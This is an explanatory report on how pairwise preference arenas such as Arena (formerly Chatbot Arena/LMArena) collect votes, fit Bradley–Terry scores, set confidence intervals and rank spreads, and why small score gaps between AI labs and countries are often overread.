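# What Pairwise Preference Arenas Reveal About Capability Gaps Between Frontier AI Labs

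## What a preference arena is and what people read from it

A preference arena is a website that shows a person two AI answers to the same question, hides which models wrote them, and records which answer the person prefers. After many such votes, a statistical model can give each AI model a single score, and the site publishes the ranking. The largest public arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and since 2026 has been called Arena, the name this report uses for it. AI companies cite its scores, and journalists and policy analysts use them as a measure of the capability gaps between companies and between countries.

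The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". Its main evidence is Arena, where the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026.

Whether the votes can support a statement like that depends on what they measure, so it helps to follow a single vote.

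### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena calls each comparison a battle. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (Arena, 2026) describes the steps. A user types a request, such as one for help with a letter to a landlord, and sees answers from two unnamed models. After the user votes, the models' names appear.

The user chooses the prompt. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who described the original system in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), left the prompt box empty so that people would ask what they wanted to know. Arena's software chooses the models, within some rules. Under Arena's policy for the rankings, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, at least one of the two models in a battle must be publicly available, but the other can be an unreleased model that a company is testing under a codename. At least a fifth of battles must pair two public models.

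On the classic ballot, a user can choose the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". A user who cannot decide after the first replies can send a follow-up message to the same two models and vote later. After the vote, Arena draws a new pair for the next message, even if the user stays in the same chat.

A vote records which answer the user chose but not why. One user may reject the right-hand letter because it cites the wrong law, and another because it rambles, but both votes affect the score in the same way. A narrow preference also counts as much as a strong one. Most voters have had little text to judge from. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, with prompts of about 95 tokens (word fragments, so perhaps 70 words) and answers of about 269 tokens. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese.

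That mix has since changed. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and in May it started counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding. Users can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote from this source picks one answer over the other.

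### Which votes count

Anonymity is the most important condition, because a voter who knows which answer came from a famous company may vote for the company. According to its *FAQ*, Arena excludes votes cast after the user has seen the models' names and votes from the mode in which users pick the two models themselves.

Users can get around the anonymity by asking the models who they are. The early system used a list of keywords, such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", to catch conversations that revealed a model's identity. Since July 2025, Arena has used a language model to find prompts that try to extract a model's identity, and it drops those conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

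Limiting duplicate prompts removes more votes, around 10% of the total. People tend to try the same riddles and test questions on every new model, and without a limit a handful of popular prompts would have too much influence on the ranking. Arena therefore limits how many battles it keeps for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts.

The remaining filter deals with voters who click at random or vote with an aim other than judging the answers. Chiang and colleagues described a test in 2024 that compares each of a user's votes with how everyone else has voted on the same pair of models, then checks whether the user's whole record is too unusual to be due to chance. Arena added a filter for statistically anomalous voters in September 2025. In January 2026 it rebuilt its pipeline to apply filters more consistently across all votes, and reported that the rankings barely moved, though models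 and boards with few votes could shift more.

These filters screen for careless voters and voters who know which models they are comparing, but not for voters who are mistaken. If a model invents a tenancy law and the user believes it, the user's vote still counts.

### From a research project to a company

The site began as a research project, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, with collaborators at Stanford and UC San Diego. It started collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 from 90,000 users by January 2024. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company was formed in April 2025 and had annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026, all from a paid evaluation service. Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, and Arena announced one of $3.1 billion in October. Arena's paying customers include AI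 labs, so it now earns money from companies it ranks.

It also runs many rankings, which it calls leaderboards or boards. People who quote "the" Arena score usually mean the score on the text board, which ranks models on "everyday chat". On 22 November 2026 that board had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). The code board, which covers web development, is much smaller. It had 391,241 votes and 90 models in June (Arena, 2026).

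The expert board, introduced in November 2025, re-ranks models on the 5.5% of prompts that Arena selects for depth of reasoning and specificity. Arena said it uses this subset because hard prompts separate models more sharply. The agent board, introduced in June 2026, ranks models on longer jobs in which they use tools. It uses measures of behaviour, such as how often the user has to correct the model, as well as preference votes. A lead on one board is therefore a poor guide to the size of a lead on another.

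### What the scores are

People often call Arena scores "Elo ratings", after the chess rating system. Elo gives each player a number and updates it after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. Early versions of the site worked this way.

Arena now uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952. It uses all the votes together to estimate one strength for each AI model, choosing the strengths whose differences best fit the observed wins and losses. Unlike Elo ratings, these estimates do not depend on the order of the battles. Chiang and colleagues switched to this method because it gives better statistical estimates. Arena still reports the results on a chess-like scale, so people still call them Elo scores, and the AI Index refers to "Elo points".

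The zero point of that scale is arbitrary, so a score of 1,527 has meaning only relative to another model's score. The difference between the two scores, called the score gap, implies what share of votes the higher-scoring model should win against the other.

Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range of scores compatible with the votes, because a different sample of battles would have given a slightly different score. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of Arena results, shows Claude Fable 5 leading the text board in early August 2026 with 1,509 points, plus or minus 6, from 17,799 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1,505, plus or minus 4, from 67,203 votes. The two ranges overlap, so the order of the models could be due to chance. More votes narrow the interval, but it accounts only for this kind of chance. If voters as a group favour something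 irrelevant, more votes will measure that preference more precisely without removing it.

Since July 2026, some new models have started with a score that Arena labels "AutoEval", which doesn't come directly from human votes. A model trained on millions of past votes predicts which answer people would prefer, and Arena updates the score when enough human votes arrive. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between these scores and the later human ones. This is good agreement with voters' preferences, but it doesn't show whether their judgments are right.

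### Why arenas became influential

When Chatbot Arena opened, most tests of AI models were fixed lists of questions with known answers. Such tests are cheap to run and repeatable, but the questions end up on the internet and then in the training data of later models, so those models may score well because they have seen the test. Strong models also reach the top of the scoring range and stay there. Some questions are also faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine popular tests that found invalid questions in all of them, from 2% in one set of mathematics questions to 42% in GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level maths problems.

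An arena avoids much of this. New prompts come in every day, so a lab cannot memorise them in advance, although some repeat and Arena removes 10% of votes as duplicates. There is also no answer key to leak. The person who asked the question judges the answers, which makes sense for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a letter or planning a holiday. Users also had a reason to come, since the site offered free access to more than 50 models by early 2024.

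The drawback of having no answer key is that the voter is the only check on whether an answer is true. Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is evidence that ordinary users can judge answers. That evidence dates from the period up to January 2024, when models were weaker and made more visible mistakes. Arena now notes that obvious failures have become rarer and the differences between models more subtle, and subtle errors are harder for a non-expert to spot.

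### Three claims that people run together

When someone points to an Arena score and concludes that a model is "winning", they could mean any of the following:

- Voters prefer model A's answers to model B's.
- Model A is more capable than model B.
- The lab or country that made model A is ahead.

Arena measures preference directly, but only for the people who visit the site and the prompts they bring. Within those limits, it is probably among the best evidence of what chatbot users like.

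A capability gap is the difference in what two models can do on tasks with checkable results, such as whether a program runs or a proof holds. Preference and capability often move together, since people dislike wrong answers when they notice them. They diverge when voters miss errors or when prompts are so easy that both models do well. On the November text board, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena listed in February 2026, had 1,503 points, and its Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, had 1,502. It seems much more likely that everyday chat is a poor place to see gains in ability than that nine months of work at Anthropic produced none. In July 2026, Arena acknowledged the difference between preference and accuracy by launching a leaderboard that also takes factual correctness into account.

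Arena ranks models, so a claim about a lab or a country needs further assumptions. A frontier lab is a company whose best models are among the strongest in the world, and comparing labs requires choosing which model represents each one, and on what date. The policy for the public leaderboard also limits it to models that are available to the public, or soon will be, so a lab's strongest internal system may not be there. On 22 November, Google, Anthropic and Meta held all of the top 15 places on the text board. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Arena had added in September, was not among them. A reader who takes the board as a ranking of labs would have to put OpenAI behind Meta, based on votes about everyday chat.

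People draw conclusions about countries from arena rankings in the same way, and just as easily. In August IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was 13 points behind the leader and concluded that Chinese models were continuing to close in on the best foreign ones. The 23 November edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) included a note that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability, but it still assessed the "domestic" models as a group. Its best Chinese entry, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was by then 39 points behind the leader.

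Stanford HAI's AI Index also charts Arena scores under a headline about the performance of American and Chinese models. A few pages later, the same chapter cites research suggesting that some models may owe part of their Arena rank to how well their makers have fitted them to the platform.

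## How votes become scores, and what a score gap means

The AI Index's 39 points are the difference between two Arena scores, and every Arena score rests on the Bradley–Terry formula for the outcome of a single battle. Chiang and colleagues write a model's strength as ξ (the Greek letter xi), and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

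$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

If A and B are equally strong, the exponent is zero and A's chance of winning is one half. As A's lead over B grows, that chance rises towards 1 without reaching it.

On Arena's chess-like scale, where the score gap is A's score minus B's, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\text{gap}/400}}$$

Both formulas describe the same curve in different units, with one unit of ξ equal to about 174 points. Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic" because it changes no prediction. The 400 is a chess convention, under which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

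| Score gap (points) | Expected vote share of the higher-scoring model | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50.7% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1.12 to 1 |
| 39 | 55.6% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

When the gap is small, every ten points add about 1.4 percentage points to the higher-scoring model's expected share of the vote. The effect shrinks as the gap grows, so the first 200 points add 26 percentage points and the next 200 add only 15. According to Stanford HAI, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other in March 2026. By the formula, Anthropic's model would therefore get about 53% of the votes against OpenAI's.

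### Finding the scores that fit the votes

The strengths that best fit the votes are the ones that would have made those votes most likely. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula assigns a probability to what happened in each battle. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole record. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

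$$\log L(\xi) = \sum_{t} \left[ H_t \log P_t + (1 - H_t) \log (1 - P_t) \right]$$

Here $P_t$ is the formula's predicted probability that the voter in battle $t$ picks the first model, and $H_t$ is 1 if the voter did so and 0 if not. The published scores make this sum as large as possible. This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

Suppose A and B meet 100 times and A wins 64. If their scores were equal, the log-likelihood of that result would be −69.3. A gap of 200 points gives a slightly higher value, −68.9, but implies 76 wins for A. A gap of 100 points implies 64 wins and gives −65.3, the highest value for any gap.

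A third model, C, loses to B by 60 votes to 40, which puts B about 70 points above C. Even with no votes comparing A and C directly, the scores imply a result. A is about 170 points above C and should take 73% of the votes. Multiplying the odds gives the same result. A beats B at 16 to 9 and B beats C at 3 to 2, so A should beat C at 8 to 3.

That prediction could be wrong. Suppose Arena then runs the missing 100 battles between A and C, and A wins only 60. The three pairings now imply that A is 100 points above B, B is 70 above C, and A is 70 above C. No set of scores can reproduce all three gaps, because the first two put A 170 points above C. The best compromise puts A 66 points above B and B 38 above C. These scores match each model's total wins (124 for A, for example) but miss the result of each pairing by nearly five votes in a hundred.

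A's lead over B has fallen from 100 points to 66, although none of the new votes compared A with B. A published gap between two models therefore also depends on how each did against the other models. The conflict between votes in this example is deliberately large, and only data can show how much real votes conflict.

In 2023, Arena stopped treating GPT-4 as one model and scored its March and June versions separately. March came out ahead, 1,201 to 1,152. But the March version had left the site at the end of June, so any comparison with models that arrived later had to be inferred. Chiang and colleagues listed three possible explanations for the result: the voters or their prompts had changed, the missing match-ups had made the comparison unfair, or people did prefer the older version. They put the March version back on the site, and its win rates held up over 1,000 new votes. The inference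 seems to have been sound in this case, though 1,000 votes is a small sample.

### Why Arena stopped updating scores after every battle

Elo uses the same curve, but after each battle it moves the two ratings by a small step:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is the result for A (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a tie), $E_A$ is A's expected result under the formula, and K sets the step size. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

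This update makes Elo ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016, then loses a battle it was slightly favoured to win and drops to 998.5, while B ends on 1,001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are reversed, so the model that won last finishes three points ahead in either case.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. An AI model with fixed parameters doesn't change, and Arena has a full record of the battles, so it doesn't need to process them one at a time.

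Arena launched with Elo, and the ratings jumped around. A smaller K would have steadied them, but new models would then have taken longer to reach their proper place. As a stopgap, Arena shuffled the battles into 1,000 random orders and combined the results. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues replaced this with the Bradley–Terry fit. The average ratings and the rankings were almost the same under both methods, but the new ratings were more stable and had better confidence intervals. Shuffling had made the old intervals too wide.

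Other researchers have also found problems with using Elo to rank language models. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues list inconsistent rankings among them. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Elo and three other rating systems to predict each vote in three public sets of Arena battles. Elo's accuracy was a median of 3.6 percentage points below that of the others.

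Another reason Arena gives for preferring Bradley–Terry is that extra terms are easy to add to the model. Arena uses such terms to adjust for answer length and formatting.

### Ties count as half a win

The Bradley–Terry formula allows only two outcomes, but Arena's classic ballot has four. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and its early code treated "both are bad" the same way.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model narrows score gaps. Suppose model A wins 40 battles against model B, loses 25 and ties 35. Counting ties as half-wins gives A 57.5% of the vote and a lead of about 53 points, while dropping them gives A 61.5% and a lead of about 82. Counting ties this way also means that a model's expected vote share differs from its chance of winning. If 35% of battles end in a tie, a model with a 55.6% share wins about 38 battles in a hundred and loses 27.

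Counting a tie as half a win assumes that a tie is evidence that the two models are equally strong. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on about 160,000 battles from Arena's text, search and vision boards, where 30–40% of votes were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicted each one from the ratings so far, and then updated the ratings. When they skipped the updates for draws, the predictions improved, even though the test still included draws. Accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. Randomly skipping the same number of updates did not improve the predictions, so the gain did not come just from using less data.

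They also found that the closeness of two models' ratings made almost no difference to how often the models drew, which suggests that a draw doesn't mean equal strength. The prompt mattered more. GPT-4.1 labelled 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Both models can probably answer those prompts correctly, so the voter has little to choose between.

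The gains are small, though. On the search votes, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Tang and colleagues used a version of Bradley–Terry that updates vote by vote, while Arena fits all its votes together, so the size of the effect on Arena's published scores is uncertain. Whether Arena should drop ties depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to forecast how satisfied visitors will be, ties are useful data because they show that visitors saw no difference. But a tie on an easy question is weak evidence about which model is stronger, since it mostly reflects the question.

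The issue has become more important since May 2026 because Arena now counts votes from converted one-model chats, and those votes include no ties. As they become a larger share of the total, score gaps could widen even if the models and voters' preferences stay the same.

### Giving every pairing its due weight

Arena matches models unevenly. Chiang and colleagues describe steering votes towards pairs of similar strength, because those take the most votes to tell apart. New models have few battles, and models that Arena has withdrawn get no new ones.

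Uneven matching can move the scores. In the earlier example of A, B and C, suppose A and B had been compared 1,000 times instead of 100, with A still winning 64% of the votes and all other results unchanged.

| Votes in the fit | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B and B–C only, 100 battles each | 100 | 70 | 170 (inferred) |
| All three pairs, 100 battles each | 66 | 38 | 104 |
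| All three pairs, but 1,000 battles for A–B | 95 | 24 | 119 |

The last two rows have identical win rates, but A's lead over B is 66 points in one and 95 in the other. With so many votes on one pairing, the fit matches that pairing closely and the others less well.

The fix is to give each battle less weight the more common its pairing is, so that A–B counts no more than A–C. This returns the third row to the figures in the second. The 2024 paper already described such weights, and in July 2025 Arena introduced an improved scheme that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear.

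If the Bradley–Terry formula described voters exactly, the weights would make no difference on average, because every pairing would imply the same strengths. The formula is only an approximation, so the weights affect which pairings it fits best. Weighting pairings equally is reasonable, but not the only option. With equal weights, a handful of votes on a rare pairing can strongly affect the scores. Arena reported wider confidence intervals after the change, and more models sharing a rank as a result.

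### What the fit takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each AI model has one strength, the same for every prompt, voter and date. The 64–36, 60–40 and 60–40 results above violate this assumption. Companies can also violate it by changing a hosted model without changing its name, and Arena requests specific dated versions to guard against this. Chiang and colleagues point out that their statistical methods still work when the formula is wrong, provided the error calculation allows for it. The confidence interval then covers the best-fitting score, which may not predict any particular pairing well.

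The scores also describe only the votes used to compute them, so applying them to chatbot users in general assumes that Arena's visitors and prompts are representative. The mix of votes affects the scores, as LMArena (2025) found after its new interface let people keep voting within one conversation. About 30% of votes came after the first in a session. Including them lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the models were the same in both calculations.

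Finally, the battles must connect all the AI models, either directly or through a chain of opponents, as B connected A and C. If one group of models had only faced each other, Arena could add 100 points to all their scores without changing the likelihood of any vote, so the gap between that group and the rest would be meaningless. For the same reason, two arenas with no model in common cannot share a scale. Withdrawn models help connect the others, and Arena keeps their battles in the calculation because they still carry information about the remaining models. A model that won every battle would also cause a problem, because the fit would raise its score without limit. Arena describes adding a small penalty on extreme strengths, which keeps the solution unique when votes are scarce.

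### Where the zero comes from

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and whoever computes the scores has to pick one. If A has 1,500 and B has 1,400, A's predicted win rate is 64%, and it is also 64% if they have 500 and 400, or 100 and 0.

Arena fixes one model's score, a step it calls anchoring. In July 2025 LMArena named the anchor as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, with a score of 1,114. Whenever Arena recalculated the board, it kept Mixtral's score the same and set the other models' scores relative to it. This makes scores from different months comparable, but any other number would have worked equally well.

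Arena has used different starting points for its scores. On the first leaderboard, which Chiang and colleagues published in May 2023, Meta's LLaMA-13B had 932 points. Arena's ranking code later fixed the same model at 800. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes a sample ranking from 2025 votes in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1,124 points. On the public board, OpenAI's o1 already had 1,405 in February of that year. Gemini's score is lower because the sample used a different starting point.

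### Why 39 points is not 2.7%

Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in the AI Index, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Ignoring sampling error, this 39-point gap means Claude would be expected to win 55.6% of the votes between them. The AI Index used style-controlled scores, so this is the expected share after removing the effects of length and formatting.

The "2.7%" comes from dividing 39 by 1,464. The 39-point difference determines the predicted vote share, but the 1,464 depends on where Arena put the zero. If Arena lowered every score by 1,000, the two models would have 503 and 464, and the gap would become 8.4% even though every predicted vote share stayed the same. If it raised every score by 1,000, the gap would be 1.6%. Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

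Percentage gaps distort the trend even though the anchor has stayed fixed, because the same point gap becomes a smaller percentage as scores rise. Arena reports that the average score of the top five text models has climbed from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Stanford HAI gives the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight model as 174 points, or 15.2%, in May 2023 and 49 points, or 3.4%, in March 2026. The lead did shrink, from an expected 73% of votes to 57%. It fell by a factor of 3.6 in points but 4.5 in percentages, because the denominator rose.

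Percentages also make almost any gap look small. Stanford HAI says the American lead over China stayed "in the single digits" over the past year. Measured against a score of 1,464, a gap reaches 10% only at 147 points, when the leader would be winning 70% of the votes.

A 39-point lead is still not large. The expected share of 55.6% is much closer to an even split than to winning every vote, so the AI Index's description of a close contest on Arena does not depend on the percentage. But very different patterns can produce the same average share. Claude could be slightly better on every prompt, or it could win every time on one prompt in nine and do no better than a coin toss on the other eight.

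## Sampling error: how small a gap the votes can resolve

Claude Opus 4.6's expected vote share of 55.6% against the best Chinese model is an estimate from a limited number of battles. The estimate's sampling error depends mainly on the number of votes.

### From votes to points

Suppose two equally strong models, A and B, meet n times. Each vote is like a coin toss, so A's share of the votes will vary around 50% with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.5/√n. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is half a percentage point.

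To express this in points, turn the Bradley–Terry formula round so that it gives the score gap for a vote share p:

$$\text{gap} = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Near an even split, each percentage point of vote share is worth about 7 points (more precisely, the slope is 400/(ln 10 × 0.25) = 695 points per unit of p). Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{standard error} \approx 695 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

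A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or ±681/√n points for n votes. For 10,000 votes that is about ±7 points. The same formula approximates the error in a single model's score if its n votes came from battles with opponents of similar strength whose scores are already well known.

IT之家's digest for 7 September 2026 gives intervals and vote counts for 13 models on the text board, so it is possible to check the formula:

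| Model | Votes | Formula | Formula if 30% of votes are ties | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 72,099 | ±2.5 | ±2.1 | ±4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27,189 | ±4.1 | ±3.5 | ±5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13,346 | ±5.9 | ±4.9 | ±6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 5,125 | ±9.5 | ±8.0 | ±9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 2,906 | ±12.6 | ±10.6 | ±11 |

The simple formula slightly overstates the error for the newcomers because it ignores ties. A tie counts as half a win, which is the average result between equal models, so ties make the vote share vary less. If 30% of votes are ties, the error shrinks by about a sixth.

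With that allowance, every published interval in the table is wider than the formula's. One reason is that the opponents' scores are also estimates. Another is that lopsided battles carry less information than even ones. A battle that the stronger model has a 76% chance of winning carries 73% as much information as an even one. Arena's reweighting probably widens the intervals most for the models with the most votes, because it gives little weight to additional battles against the same few popular opponents.

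The curve ±√(564²/n + 3.4²), where n is the number of votes, matches 12 of the 13 published intervals to the nearest point. The 3.4 term doesn't shrink as votes accumulate. The curve is fitted to only one week's board, but it suggests that extra votes do little to narrow the intervals after about 50,000.

### How many votes it takes to separate two models

The number of votes needed rises with the square of the precision, so halving the gap takes four times as many votes.

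| True gap (points) | Direct battles for the gap to equal 1.96 standard errors | Direct battles for an 80% chance of detecting it | Votes per model before published intervals stop overlapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 18,500 | 37,900 | never, on the September pattern |
| 10 | 4,600 | 9,500 | about 24,000 |
| 20 | 1,160 | 2,400 | about 3,600 |
| 40 | 290 | 590 | about 800 |

The second column gives the minimum number of battles, at which chance would still hide the gap about half the time. The third column gives a safer number. Both columns assume no ties and that the two models meet each other directly. The last column uses the fitted curve, because the Arena scores come mostly from battles against other opponents.

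Requiring that two models' confidence intervals not overlap is stricter than testing whether the difference between them is significant. If each model has an interval of ±5 and their errors are independent, the interval for the difference is about ±7, because the errors partly cancel. An 8-point gap would then be statistically significant even though the two models' intervals overlap.

On these figures, sampling error is not a serious objection to the 39-point American lead over China. A few thousand votes per model would be enough to show that voters preferred Claude.

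The gaps between American labs are harder to resolve. Stanford HAI gives the best models' scores in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI, without confidence intervals. If each model had about 25,000 votes, the interval for any difference would be about ±7, and Anthropic's leads of 8 and 9 points over xAI and Google would be barely significant. With 5,000 votes each, which is plausible for recent releases, the interval would be about ±13, and either lead could be due to chance. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI would be significant either way. Confirming xAI's one-point lead over Google would take more than 460,000 direct battles.

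The same uncertainty applies to the claim that the labs have converged. With 5,000 votes each, an 8-point lead for Anthropic over xAI is compatible with anything from a 5-point deficit to a 21-point lead.

### How Arena calculates the intervals

Until July 2025, Arena used the bootstrap to estimate a confidence interval for each model's score. It drew many random sets of battles from the existing ones, with some battles appearing several times in a set and others not at all, and recalculated every score for each set. The spread of a model's scores gave its interval. This works, but it requires refitting the whole leaderboard for every set.

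Arena then switched to a closed-form equation, which gives the interval from a single fit. It relies on the central limit theorem for M-estimators (estimates that, like these scores, come from maximising or minimising a sum over the data). In its standard form, the equation is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\xi}) \approx H^{-1} S\, H^{-1}$$

Here H measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best-fit values, and S measures how much individual votes differ from the fitted predictions. For two equally strong models with no ties, the equation reduces to the 347/√n formula.

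In LMArena's example for its ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124.07 and a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.29. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the rating gives an interval from 1,117.61 to 1,130.53.

Arena reported that the two methods gave almost the same intervals, so the wider ones that July came from the reweighting.

### Rank spread, and why first place is often a tie

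Arena also turns the intervals into a range of possible ranks for each model, which it calls the rank spread. Arena defines the two ends like this:

- Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

Applying these rules to the top ten of 7 September, and ignoring everything below tenth place, gives:

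| Place | Model | Interval | Rank spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,502–1,512 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,493–1,515 | 1–10 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,485–1,503 | 1–10 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1,487–1,497 | 4–10 |

Muse Spark 1.1 can't rank higher than fourth because three models have lower limits above its upper limit of 1,497. Six of the ten models could be first. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eighth place, is one of them because it had only 5,125 votes, so its interval is wide. Including the models below tenth place could widen some of these rank spreads.

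Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can hide a real difference. Claude Fable 5 leads Muse Spark 1.1 by 15 points, and their intervals are separated by 5 points. Their rank spreads still overlap, from fourth to sixth, because of the other models between them. Scores and intervals are more useful than rank spreads for comparing two particular models.

Readers may not see the rank spread. Arena's *March 2026* (2026), a monthly round-up, lists it among the columns that users can choose to display. The main ranking gives each model a unique place, so only one model can be first. In mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522, and IT之家 reported them as joint first. A week later the gap was 7 points, and IT之家 still called them close. In the same edition, only 2 points separated the models in seventh to tenth place.

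On boards with fewer votes, the ranks can be almost uninformative. On Arena's mathematics board in October 2026, the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. Sargent and colleagues propose narrowing these ranges by adding an AI judge's predictions to the human votes and using the human votes to correct the judge's bias. Their method saved up to 53% of evaluation costs in simulations, but they also prove that, with an imperfect judge, some random sampling of human votes is still necessary.

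Chance also tends to inflate the top-ranked model's score. If six equally strong models each had an interval of ±5, the highest score would on average be about 3 points too high. Labs that test several versions privately and publish the best one benefit from the same effect.

New models' scores can change a lot. On 3 August, the day after Arena added Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max to the text board, IT之家 listed it at 1,496. By 7 September it had 1,480 points from 13,346 votes, and its gap to the leader had grown from 13 points to 27. Some of that fall was probably chance, but changes in who was voting or what they were voting on could also have contributed.

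### How few votes can change the leader

Intervals describe how much the results could change with another random sample of votes. Two groups of researchers have instead studied the smallest number of existing votes that someone would have to remove or change to alter the ranking.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) used public data from several arenas to estimate how much removing each vote would shift the gap between two closely ranked models. They then deleted the most influential votes and refitted all the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

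In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two changed which model ranked first. Both were losses by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook the January 2024 version.

Losses like these have a large influence for single votes because a vote moves a score in proportion to how surprising it is. But for a model with 5,000 votes, deleting one loss in a battle it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by only about an eighth of a point. The two GPT-4 versions must therefore have been almost exactly level.

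A second experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. They deleted a random 1% of the votes in one dataset 100 times, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of the trials. When they deleted 0.1%, the leader stayed the same in 97% of trials. Those rates imply that the lead was less than a tenth of a standard error, so the confidence intervals would already have shown a tie. In the other eight datasets, the leader never changed when they deleted 1% at random.

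The number of targeted deletions needed to change the leader varied widely:

| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions that changed the leader | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

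MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, and Huang and colleagues think this is why its ranking was much more robust. The leader's margin could also explain part of the difference, since they found that close scores are easier to reverse. The basketball result suggests that this fragility is not limited to chatbot rankings or careless voters.

These percentages look alarming partly because deleting the most damaging votes changes a result far more than deleting votes at random. Suppose A wins 5,100 of its 10,000 battles with B. That lead is two standard errors, which is statistically significant by the usual test, but deleting 200 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, removes it. With a million battles, a lead of two standard errors would disappear after 2,000 deletions, or 0.2%. The share of votes that must be deleted to overturn an equally significant result therefore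 falls as the dataset grows.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the test on Arena-style ranks, which treat models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. They then had to delete 29 votes instead of two to change which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena, which is still only 0.05% of the votes.

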